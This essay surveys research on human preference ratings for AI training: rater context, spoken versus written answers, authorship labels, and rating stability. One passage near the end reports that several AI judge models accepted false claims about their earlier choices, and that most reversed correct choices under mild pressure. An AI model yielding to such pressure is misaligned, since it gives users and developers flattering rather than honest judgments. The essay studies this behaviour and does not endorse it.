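The results also don't show that more reasoning makes answers less useful. Scale classifies only 12.4% of Showdown's prompts as coding and 4.0% as reasoning tasks, and most are easy enough for someone with a high school or undergraduate education. When Scale compared Claude models with and without extended reasoning, reasoning helped on difficult prompts but made little difference on easy ones. GPT-5 did no better on the coding prompts, but Scale points out that these may not resemble the programming work OpenAI optimised it for. A developer who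 wants to know whether extra reasoning is worth the wait therefore needs raters who bring difficult problems.

Scale also sells human ratings to AI developers, and it presents GPT-5's low rank as evidence that tests of ability can't replace human preferences. This is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't mean the votes are wrong. Scale promises not to give outsiders the votes behind the ranking, or similar data less than 60 days old. That makes it harder for developers to train a model to rank highly, but also makes the ranking harder to check.

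### The same words read and heard

People increasingly speak to assistants, but developers often make training data for voice models by converting text to speech. This assumes that people prefer the same answer whether they read it or hear it. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested the assumption with 100 prompts, each with two answers. Of the 94 raters, some read the answers and others heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. They scored each answer on a slider from 1 to 100, then chose the better one or called a tie.

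Listeners and readers gave about equally reliable ratings. The reliability measure is 1 when differences between raters have no effect on the scores. When scores were averaged over about nine raters per answer, it was 0.81 for listeners and 0.74 for readers, a difference that could be chance. For a single rater, it was only 0.31 and 0.24.

Readers and listeners gave the higher average score to the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, when chance would give about 50. This low agreement probably overstates the effect of listening, because two groups of readers would also have disagreed about many close pairs, and the main analysis doesn't compare two groups of readers. Agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with a larger difference in scores.

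A further test gives better evidence that listening mattered. A statistical model fitted the scores significantly better when it let the effect of listening vary from prompt to prompt. On average, listening favoured neither answer, so it seems to have changed preferences in different directions for different prompts. A developer therefore can't correct text ratings for use with speech by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

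The raters' comments suggest one reason. Readers mentioned "detail" more often, while listeners more often used the words "user" and "help". Both groups gave longer answers higher scores, but the effect was about 40% stronger for readers. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.045), but the difference makes sense because listeners can't skim an answer or see at a glance how long it is.

The earlier conversation may matter too. Forty of the prompts made sense only with the turn before them. For these, the winner changed between reading and listening in 68% of cases, compared with 35% for the others. This suggests that whether raters read or hear the answers matters more when a prompt comes from the middle of a conversation. Every rater could read the earlier conversation, so the experiment doesn't show what happens without it.

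The prompts came from PRISM, a dataset in which people had rated the answers to their own questions, so Broukhim and colleagues could compare outsiders' ratings with those of the original askers. Readers' scores averaged within half a point of the askers', while listeners' averaged about seven points higher. Similar averages don't show that outsiders and askers preferred the same answers, because outsiders could overrate half the answers and underrate the rest and still match the askers' average.

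### Trying the result

Reading is a poor way to judge some answers. For example, code that looks fine may produce a game that freezes on the second screen. On Code Arena, a public site, two unnamed models each build a website from a user's description, and the user can try both before voting for the better one.

Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, took 6,858 of these comparisons, keeping only those in which users had spent between one and ten minutes with the websites. They then measured how well AI judges predicted the votes from different kinds of evidence. For one kind, an AI agent took 30 actions on each website, such as clicking and typing, and the judge received a record of what happened. The results for one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, were:

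| Evidence given to the judge | Agreement with users' votes |
|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and a screenshot | 67.6% |
| Code, a screenshot and the record of use | 69.1% |

A second judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, showed no significant improvement with either addition. A reward model the team trained on earlier votes improved from 68.2% to 70.2% with records of use. Trying a website therefore reveals something about users' preferences that code and a screenshot don't, but the gain is small. These figures are for AI judges, though, and don't show how users would have voted without trying the websites. A developer could find out by randomly assigning raters to see either screenshots or the working websites.

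Records of use also helped a judge check whether particular functions worked, raising its accuracy from 77.0% to 81.6%. Chi and colleagues then trained a model to build websites, using a reward model given only records of use. Compared with using a reward model given only code, this reduced the share of websites that failed to build by 7.2 percentage points and left overall quality about the same.

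But people who can try the products don't always vote for the one that works better. Liu and colleagues compared 197 human votes on pairs of web applications with scores from an automated test of appearance, ease of use and fit with the request. The votes and scores agreed in 168 cases, and disagreed on only one of the 50 pairs with the largest differences in score. In that pair, the rater passed over a working Sudoku game for a more polished game that crashed soon after the player entered it.

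The rater may not have reached the crash, or may have seen it and still preferred the design. We can't tell which from the vote alone, though a record of the rater's clicks might have shown it. Carelessness is less likely, because six other annotators reviewed all the votes and corrected those they thought irresponsible. One such case among 50 suggests that raters seldom prefer a clearly worse application. Still, looks are a weak guide to function, as the automated scores for appearance and ease of use had a correlation of 0.36 across applications.

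It therefore makes sense to give raters a task, such as completing one game of Sudoku, and to ask whether each application worked before asking which one they prefer. A developer can then decide how much a good design should count when the application crashes, instead of leaving that decision to each rater.

### What to supply for each use

Giving raters more context makes rating slower and more expensive. In the study of text and audio, listeners took 136 seconds per pair, compared with 79 for readers. Few developers have the time and money to recreate every condition of real use for every rating, so they should start with the ones that matter most for what the ratings are meant to predict. The table gives a starting point. Where evidence is limited, as it is for waiting time, a small experiment with and without the extra context would show whether the context is worth adding.

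| Use | What to supply |
|---|---|
| Everyday chat | The whole conversation so far and a sentence about the asker's purpose. Show some raters only one answer. |
| Personal advice, or a letter to a relative | The background the asker gave and what he plans to do with the answer. Let him judge it himself if possible. |
| Difficult technical questions | Problems from people who do this work, time to check the answers, and typical values for unfamiliar features. |
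| Slow reasoning models | One answer at a time, after the delay that users would experience. |
| Voice assistants | Spoken answers, with the order varied between raters, and the earlier conversation. |
| Websites, games and other software | A working version, a task to complete, and separate questions about whether it works and which version the rater prefers. Record what the rater tries. |
| Helping people choose between two assistants | Both answers side by side, if people will compare the assistants that way before they choose. |

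## Hiding or showing who wrote the answer

People who use ChatGPT know that an AI model made by OpenAI wrote the answer. Raters who compare answers for training usually know that AI models wrote both, but not which models. Labeling the source of each answer would make rating more like real use, but it could also distort the raters' judgment.

### What a name adds

Hiding the source protects ratings against loyalty and prejudice. Suppose one rater pays for Claude and another distrusts OpenAI. If they see the models' names when comparing Claude with an OpenAI model, both may lean towards Claude whenever the answers are close in quality. The reward model receives only the prompt and the text, without the names, so it learns to give higher scores to whatever Claude's answers have in common, such as a certain tone or way of using headings. The assistant in training then picks up these habits.

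But a name can also be useful. A rater who knows that a model often invents citations has a good reason to check them. In the 1920s, the literary critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the poets' names. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, quotes George Orwell's account. Some students praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes but responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne. Orwell was sure that most of them would have admired the sonnet if they had seen Donne's name. The name might have made them pretend to like it, or it might have made them read a difficult poem more patiently.

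Sometimes people care who wrote a text, and a blind comparison of two drafts can't measure that. If the estranged sister learns that an assistant wrote her brother's letter, for example, she can no longer take it as a sign that he looked for the words himself.

### Blind tests of AI and human writing

On March 9, 2026, Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson of the New York Times published a quiz called "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?" Readers saw five pairs of short passages and picked the one they liked better in each pair. One passage was by a well-known author and the other by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. According to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*, more than 86,000 people took the quiz and 54% preferred the AI passages.

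The way the Times selected the passages limits what we can conclude from this figure. In *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, Tures quotes the newspaper as saying that it "asked A.I. to choose an existing piece of strong writing" and then to write its own version. The AI model therefore helped choose the human passages it was compared with, as the blogger mleddy (2026) points out in *AI or Humans?*. The human passages were also fragments of longer works, while Claude could write a passage to stand alone.

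The online post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* gives the results for each pair:

| Human passage | Readers who chose the AI passage |
|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 48% |

These figures average 51.2%, not 54%. The Times may have counted on a different day, or counted readers who mostly chose AI rather than every choice. Either way, the AI model's lead comes entirely from the Sagan pair, because the other four average just under 48%. Even with many readers, five pairs are so few that the average could easily have been ten percentage points higher or lower with different passages. The quiz is good evidence that many readers don't prefer famous authors to Claude in short extracts, but it doesn't show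 that people generally prefer AI writing.

Porter and Machery (2024), in an earlier and more careful study called *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, took five lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT-3.5, now several generations old, for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, whatever their quality. In one experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, half by a named poet and half by ChatGPT, and guessed which were which. In another, people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and rhythm.

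People did slightly worse than chance at guessing whether a poem was written by AI or a human, and they rated the AI poems more highly. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand. When people explained their guesses, they used phrases like "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. Of the participants, 90.4% read poetry a few times a year or less, but those with more experience of poetry did not guess measurably better.

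Davis accepts this explanation but objects to the claim that the poems are indistinguishable. He found that a simple rule about rhyme schemes and stanza lengths identifies about 88% of both the AI and the human poems. He also notes that few of the ten poets wrote for a mass audience, and suspects that Rudyard Kipling or Robert Frost might have done better. So the study compared easy poems with difficult ones as much as AI poems with human ones. Preferring the easy ones may be reasonable, but a developer can learn little from that preference about who should write them.

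### What happens when people see a label

Researchers measure the effect of a source label by keeping the text the same and changing only what they tell people about its author. Porter and Machery did this with poems, and the technology site eWeek reports that people viewed a poem more negatively when told that AI had written it.

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans tested the effect in 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. People rated poems and stories, mostly by ChatGPT, after reading that either AI or a person had written them. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, or about 0.3 points for a story that would otherwise score 5 out of 7.

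*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) tested several ways to remove the penalty. The researchers varied the stories' characters and point of view, gave the AI model a name and a gender, and had people read about its impressive abilities. None of this reliably reduced the penalty. People told that a person had used AI as a tool judged the story just as harshly as those told that AI had written it alone. The best explanation for the lower ratings was that people found the writing less authentic.

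In one of these experiments, the researchers asked some of the 3,590 participants to judge a text as art and others to judge it on objective qualities such as coherence. The penalty was about the same in both groups. This suggests that guidelines telling raters to be objective won't remove the effect of a label, and that developers who want to avoid the effect have to hide the source.

Stories are a special case because readers may value them partly as a record of someone's experience. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to a conversation with an assistant. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described an emotional experience of their own and received a reply written by AI. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants found it more empathic and supportive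 than the others did, and felt better after reading it.

The size of the penalty depended on what the reply offered. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes a study in which the researchers prompted the AI model for three kinds of empathy:

- **Cognitive empathy** means understanding what someone feels. People rated these replies almost the same under either label.
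- **Affective empathy** means sharing the feeling. People rated these replies higher when they believed that a person had written them.
- **Motivational empathy** means caring about someone and wanting to help. Here too, people gave higher ratings when they believed the reply came from a person.

This makes sense if people accept that an AI model can work out how they feel, but not that it feels anything itself or cares about them.

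Other participants could choose between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. Many chose to wait, and some waited only so that a person would read what they had written, even without replying. Those who chose AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports that people were willing to wait days or even weeks. They probably only said they would wait that long, since few online experiments keep participants for weeks. Still, waiting means giving up time, so these results are better evidence than ratings alone that people care who replies.

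Some participants who had received a "human" reply suspected that AI had helped write it, though nobody had told them so. Rubin and colleagues found that these participants perceived less empathy and support. This is a concern for the brother who signs an assistant's draft, because his sister may react the same way if she merely suspects that he had help. However, the researchers did not assign these suspicions at random, so people may have become suspicious because they already disliked the reply.

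In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Dora Zhao (2025), a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the first of the nine studies with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and analysed data from 272 participants. People who thought a person had replied rated the reply's empathy 9.15 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.46 for those who thought AI had. (These averages come from the statistical output. Zhao reports 8.94 and 8.03 in the text, without explaining the difference.) The label again had its clearest effect on affective and motivational empathy. The link with suspected AI help was in the same direction as before, but was too weak in this smaller sample to rule out chance.

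All these experiments compare "AI" with "human", so they don't show what would happen if raters saw "Claude" above one answer and "GPT" above the other. The blind votes from Search Arena and Showdown don't show this either. To measure the effect of brands, a developer could show the same pairs to three groups, one with the correct names, one with the names swapped and one with no names. If preferences move with the swapped names, the brand is affecting the ratings. Hiding the names may not remove this effect completely, because regular users may recognise a model from its style.

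### Why the estimates differ

A more recent study, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), seems to contradict these results. Each participant read and rated five texts giving advice to a friend facing a break-up. The texts came from a set of 100, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Regardless of who had written them, the researchers told some participants that all five were by people, told others that all five were by AI, and gave a third group no information about who wrote them.

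In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the AI label lowered ratings slightly, but the researchers reported no effect because the result (p = 0.038) missed their significance threshold of 0.01. They had excluded another 288 people who failed to recall their instructions correctly at the end. These failures suggested that the label had been too easy to miss. In a second experiment, with 500 participants, every page repeated the label beside a picture of a person or a robot. This time, the AI label clearly lowered ratings of overall quality (p = 0.002) and of emotional empathy (also called affective empathy).

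Festor and colleagues conclude that there is only limited evidence of a penalty for AI. But their figures are not very different from the others:

| What people rated | Human label | AI label | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written advice, first experiment | 3.64 out of 5 | 3.52 | 3% |
| AI-written advice, first experiment | 4.13 out of 5 | 3.91 | 5% |
| All advice, second experiment | 3.91 out of 5 | 3.60 | 8% |
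| Replies to people's own experiences, Stanford replication | 9.15 out of 10 | 8.46 | 8% |
| Creative writing, average of 16 experiments | | | 6.2% |

Percentages are a rough guide because they depend on where a scale starts. A fairer measure divides the difference by the standard deviation, or how widely ratings spread around their average. This gives 0.26 for the second advice experiment, 0.34 for Rubin and colleagues' first study and 0.47 for the replication. The penalty for advice still looks smaller, but much of the apparent contradiction comes from the strict threshold in the first experiment and a label that many people missed.

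The most important reason for the remaining difference may be that Rubin and colleagues' participants received a reply to something that had happened to them, while participants in the advice experiments judged texts meant for someone else. A person who has just described a bereavement probably cares more about whether anyone read it. The texts may also matter, because Festor and colleagues used the advice that earlier readers had found most human-sounding, and GPT-4 had written its share under instructions to sound human. Festor and colleagues also measured each kind of empathy with a single question, which makes small effects harder to detect.

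Another possibility they raise is that people are getting used to AI. There is little sign of this yet, since Zhao's replication from December 2025 found a larger penalty than the original study did.

The advice experiments also show that the penalty for an AI label doesn't always outweigh the quality of the text. When both were correctly labeled, AI-written advice still scored higher than human-written advice (3.91 vs. 3.64). If these participants had chosen between the two with correct labels, many might still have preferred the AI advice.

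### Do blind raters guess the author?

In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the journalist Max Read argues that people still judge the source of a text when it is hidden. He starts from the finding that people prefer text labelled as human, even when AI wrote it. In blind tests, people notice differences in style but misread them, taking the smooth text for human and the strange or difficult text for AI. Read suggests that they guess the author first and then prefer whatever they think is human. If so, people who pick the AI passage in a blind test prefer human writing but are bad at recognising it.

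Some people treated the Times quiz as a guessing game. Tures writes that he got 60% "right", although the question was which passage he liked better. Readers knew from the title that one passage in each pair came from AI, which encouraged them to guess.

Porter and Machery found the reverse, that people's liking for the AI poems contributed to their belief that a person had written them. Both accounts could be partly true, and the poems' simplicity could also separately lead people to like them and to guess that a person wrote them.

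A rough calculation suggests that people's guesses about authorship can't explain much of their preference for AI poems. Read reports that people guessed correctly 46.6% of the time. Since half the poems came from AI, people judged AI poems to be human-written about 6.8 percentage points more often than they did human poems. If believing in a human author raises a rating by 0.34 standard deviations, as in Rubin and colleagues' first study, the mistaken guesses would give AI poems an average advantage of only about 0.02 standard deviations (0.068 × 0.34).

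Guesses about authorship might affect choices more in a quiz that sets AI against people. If readers always chose the passage they thought was human, and guessed as badly as the poetry readers, they would choose AI 53.4% of the time, close to the 54% reported for the Times quiz. Read's argument can therefore explain that result, but only if readers based their choices almost entirely on those guesses.

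The advice experiments provide a more direct test, because each participant believed that all five texts had the same kind of author. Participants who saw a label should have had little reason to guess the author, yet they still preferred the AI-written advice. It scored 0.49 points higher than human-written advice when both were labeled as human, 0.39 points higher when both were labeled as AI, and 0.48 points higher without labels. This is strong evidence that people liked the AI advice for reasons other than who they thought wrote it. But participants without labels may never have wondered whether AI was involved, so the result doesn't rule out Read's explanation for a quiz that raises the question.

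A better test would have people compare the same pairs of passages after being told different things about authorship. Researchers would tell some that people wrote both passages, some that AI wrote both, some that one came from each, and some nothing. If Read's account is right, the preference for AI passages should be strongest among those who know there is one of each and have to guess which is which. If the preference is equally strong in every group, guessing isn't causing it.

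Researchers could also teach people to tell AI poems from human ones. Davis expects that readers would identify the poems easily after seeing five examples of each kind. If people prefer poems they believe are human, this training should move them towards the human poems, but if they just like easy poems, it should change little. Another test would be to repeat the Times quiz every year with the same passages, to check Read's prediction that tastes will change as people learn what AI writing sounds like. He notes that readers on social media are already suspicious of em dashes.

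Read also points out that these quizzes resemble RLHF, so AI models unsurprisingly do well in them. A version of his argument may apply to training. Raters usually know that both answers come from AI, but they may still prefer the one that sounds less like it. A reward model would then learn to avoid whatever people currently associate with AI, and those associations could change faster than the developer collects new ratings. A developer can test for this preference by removing the em dashes from one of two identical answers and seeing whether raters prefer the edited version.

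### When a label changes the order of two answers

Even a large penalty for AI authorship may not affect a reward model. Suppose a woman asks an assistant what to do after her father's death. One answer is warm and consoling, and the other is a factual list of the people and offices she needs to contact. Raters who don't know the source score the warm answer 7.0 out of 10 and the factual one 6.5. The table shows what might happen when other raters learn that AI wrote both. The numbers are invented except the 6.2%, which comes from the experiments on creative writing.

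| Condition | Warm answer | Factual answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 7.0 | 6.5 | Warm |
| Both lose 0.6 points | 6.4 | 5.9 | Warm |
| Both lose 6.2% | 6.57 | 6.10 | Warm |
| Warm loses 1.0, factual loses 0.2 | 6.0 | 6.3 | Factual |

If both answers lose the same number of points, the difference between them stays at 0.5, so the Bradley–Terry probabilities don't change. An equal percentage loss narrows the difference slightly but can't reverse the order. The order reverses only when the leading answer's extra penalty is larger than its lead. Here the warm answer led by 0.5 points but loses 0.8 points more than the factual one. If these were Bradley–Terry scores, the chance that a rater prefers the warm answer would fall from 62% to 43%.

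Whether labels would change the training data therefore depends on whether the penalty is larger for some kinds of answers than for others, which an average, such as the 6.2% for creative writing, can't show. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that it is, because the penalty fell mainly on replies that expressed shared feeling and care. If the same is true of ordinary chat, training on blind comparisons may produce an assistant that is warmer than people want when they know it is an AI model.

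The evidence for this is still indirect. Rubin and colleagues asked how empathic a reply was, not whether people preferred it to a factual answer. In the first advice experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of AI-written advice by about the same amount for cognitive empathy (0.20 points) as for motivational empathy (0.19). The penalties are modest. If warm answers lost 0.7 points out of 10, as in Zhao's replication, and factual answers lost nothing, the ranking could reverse only in pairs where the warm answer led by less than 0.7 points.

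### When to hide the source and when to collect both

The example suggests that a developer should collect ratings both with and without a source label if the recipient will probably know who wrote the text and this knowledge could affect one answer more than the other. Otherwise, hiding the source is enough.

Users know that an AI model wrote the answers they get, but there is little reason to expect this to hurt one piece of code, or one explanation of a tax form, more than another. For these comparisons, hiding the source is simpler and avoids prejudice. Consolation, personal advice and apologies are different because some answers claim more feeling than others, and knowing that an AI wrote them might hurt those answers more. Medical advice may also need to be rated both with the source hidden and with it shown. Festor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Reis and colleagues in which people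 were less willing to follow medical advice if they believed that AI had helped to write it. Showing the source might therefore hurt an answer that asks the reader to take a risk more than one that suggests seeing a doctor.

Raters should normally not see brand names when their ratings will train a reward model, because the model can't separate a preference for the brand from a preference for the text. Showing the names makes sense when a company wants to forecast which assistant people will subscribe to, because customers will see them too.

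For a letter, the developer also has to consider the recipient. The brother knows that an assistant wrote the draft, but his sister may not. The developer could therefore present each draft to one group of raters as a letter from a brother, and tell a second group that he had help from an assistant. If the first group prefers the long, warm draft and the second prefers the three plain sentences, the best draft depends on how likely the sister is to find out about the help.

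To collect ratings both with and without a label, the developer should randomly assign raters to see the label or not. The same rater shouldn't judge a pair under both conditions, because they may try to be consistent or to hide a prejudice. The label should appear on every page, and raters who see it should be asked to recall it at the end. The developer should also record who the other raters thought wrote the text, because people who are told nothing may judge it much as if a person had written it. In the first advice experiment, AI-written texts scored 4.08 without a label, 4.13 with a human label and 3.91 with an AI label.

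If blind and labelled ratings disagree, the developer has to decide which to use. Labelled ratings are probably better for predicting how users will react, but they aren't always the better guide for training. Raters' reasons can help the developer choose. If a rater marks down "I feel your pain" because an AI model wrote it, the rater has noticed that the claim may be false, and the assistant should probably stop making it. But marking down a correct calculation for the same reason shows only prejudice, so the blind rating is more useful in that case.

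Detecting such disagreements takes many raters. Zhao calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of 0.34 standard deviations requires about 137 people in each of two groups. Detecting a difference of that size between the label's effects on warm and factual answers would require about 274 people in each of four groups, or nearly 1,100 in total, if each person rated only one answer. The developer needs fewer raters if each one judges both kinds of answers under one label, because a generous rater tends to be generous to both, and that generosity cancels out when the developer compares the ratings.

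## Checking whether the ratings are stable and what drives them

Even with good raters, full context and a hidden source, a developer usually has just one judgment per rater on each pair of answers. Suppose a contractor prefers the long, warm letter to the three plain sentences on Monday but would pick the plain sentences on Thursday. Monday's rating is then weak evidence of what he wants, let alone of what the brother will want to send. Even if he picks the warm letter every time, the developer still doesn't know whether he likes its warmth or just its length.

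### From no opinion to a settled preference

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on some political issues, people asked the same question months apart gave almost random answers. Many of them apparently had no opinion but gave one anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference ratings have the same problem and divides ratings into four kinds.

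| Kind of rating | What the rater does | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no preference but answers because the task requires it | Remove it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
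| Genuine preference | Expresses a real view, which may be weak | Train on it |

A single rating looks the same in all four cases, so telling them apart requires asking the same rater again. The developer can repeat the item later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or ask about several items that involve the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues treat changes over time mainly as a sign of non-attitudes, and changes with the wording as a sign of constructed preferences. None of these tests detects a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else.

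The researchers looked for such changes in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated answers to their own questions. They found 44 cases in which someone rated the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a model's reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

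We can't use these numbers to estimate how common non-attitudes are, because the team selected the cases for their inconsistency. The classification also depended partly on the topic, since the researchers assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. Some of the ratings may have changed simply because PRISM participants rated several answers to the same message together. A greeting may have scored 50 beside a friendlier one and 100 beside a worse one.

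The paper's broader count has a similar weakness. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical prompts rated by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart, but only 65 of these involved the same answer. In the rest, the person may have liked one answer more.

Wording effects are easier to see in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Large differences were much rarer for a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5%) than for the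 reactor prompts (24.2%).

The paper's best-known result is that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" here refers to varied scores across prompts on the same theme, rather than different scores for the same prompt. The team grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts that person had rated. Someone who gives one privacy question 90 and another 10 therefore looks inconsistent, even if they have good reasons and would give each question the same score every time.

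The verdicts came from simulated panels of five raters. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed which side won on 17 prompts, but drawing them only from the less consistent half also changed it on 11. The result is therefore better evidence of how much verdicts depend on who is on a small panel than of how consistent each rater is.

The more consistent raters judged prompts more severely, by 13.2 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues present this gap as the shift that filtering causes, but removing the less consistent half of the raters moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points, half the gap. The less consistent raters may have been careless, or they may have judged each prompt on its details. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

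### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had never made, an effect called choice blindness.

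Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with AI answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. After some of the comparisons, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the answer the person had rejected. It did not identify the answer by letter or show the other answer.

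People noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One person who missed the swap had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The rejected answer he then saw wrongly called Lucifer a planet, but he praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

The reasons people gave suggest that they had not always forgotten their original preference, though.

| What the rater wrote | Share of swaps |
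|---|---|
| Noticed the swap | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer he had chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer he had rejected | 21.0% |
| Gave only vague reasons | 35.5% |

AI models first sorted these reasons, and a person then checked the sorting. When raters missed the swap and gave specific reasons, those reasons matched the original choice more often than the swapped one.

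Wu takes the experiment as evidence that preferences depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. But participants made their choices before the swap, so the experiment didn't test whether they would choose differently next time. Many of the pairs may also have been close, because participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. People have little reason to remember which of two equally poor answers they just picked.

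If a software error records the wrong answer, raters who see only that answer will rarely catch it, so a confirmation page should show both answers. Wu mentions an error in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that people discovered only months after the data came out. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Reasons that raters write afterwards are weak evidence of why they chose an answer.

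AI judges don't reliably solve the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the other answer. Nine of them accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, but the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its earlier message contained its choice without its reasoning, so it had probably been catching the false claim by rereading its own explanation. When Wu instead described the models' choices correctly but urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time.

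### Asking the same rater again

Test–retest agreement measures stability directly. It is how often the same rater gives the same judgment when asked again later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember personal details, includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal details and one without. They could rate either answer much or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

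| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Unstable judgments limit how well anyone can predict them. Suppose a rater has a usual side for each pair and picks it with probability q every time. He agrees with himself if he picks his usual side twice or the other side twice, so:

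agreement = q² + (1 - q)²

Solving for q gives:

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement - 1)) / 2

For strong preferences, 73.9% agreement gives a q of 0.846, and for slight preferences, 58.6% agreement gives 0.707. Even a perfect predictor, which picks the rater's usual side for every pair, would match only about 85% of his strong judgments and 71% of his slight ones, because he departs from his usual side the rest of the time.

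This calculation relies on several assumptions:

- **Every pair has the same q.** Suppose instead that raters are certain about some pairs and toss a coin for the others. Agreement of 73.9% then means that they are certain about 47.8% of pairs. A perfect predictor would get all of those right and half of the rest, which is 73.9% again. Depending on how q varies, the ceiling therefore lies between 73.9% and 84.6% for strong preferences, and between 58.6% and 70.7% for slight ones.
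- **There are no ties.** All 75 comparisons had a winner the first time. On the repeat, raters could call the answers about the same, and the study apparently counted this as disagreement. If six of the 12 mismatches among strong preferences were ties, raters who picked a side both times agreed in 34 of 40 cases. The upper estimate of the ceiling would then be about 92%.
- **The two judgments are independent and the usual side stays the same.** Raters who remembered their first choice may have repeated it, which would make them look more stable than they are. Raters who changed their minds for good during the three days would make the judgments look less predictable than they are.

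The sample of ten people is also very small. Even if we treat the 46 strong judgments as independent, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84%. The difference in agreement between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. People plausibly waver more over slight preferences, but ten people are too few to show by how much.

The researchers nevertheless dropped the slight preferences and tested their reward model only on strong ones. It predicted 72.8% of them, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% test–retest agreement. But a better reward model could exceed 73.9%, perhaps by as much as 11 percentage points, unless raters chose at random on all the pairs they were unsure about. Inconsistency in either of a rater's two judgments can lower test–retest agreement, whereas a model's predictions can be consistent.

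Test–retest agreement also helps to interpret disagreement between raters. If two people usually prefer the same response in each pair and are equally consistent, they will agree with each other as often as each agrees with their own earlier ratings. In Search Arena, users and experts agreed 68% of the time, the same as the overall figure in this repeat test. The tasks were different, so the match may be a coincidence. But a developer who doesn't know how often raters agree with themselves can't tell how much of the disagreement between raters comes from differences in taste.

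A useful repeat test can be inexpensive. About 300 repeated comparisons would measure agreement of 74% to within five percentage points either way, or somewhat less precisely if they came from only a few raters. The developer should leave enough time for raters to forget their first choices, swap the positions of the two answers in some of the repeats, and count ties separately from reversals.

### Close calls that nobody has predicted

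HUMAINE, a much larger project, has run into a limit, and it is not known whether unstable ratings cause it. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, runs the project. Participants talk to two unnamed models about a subject of their choice, compare them on task performance, communication style, flow, and trust and ethics, and then pick an overall winner. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, by June 2026 the study had 50,769 votes with a clear winner, from 23,707 people in Britain and the United States.

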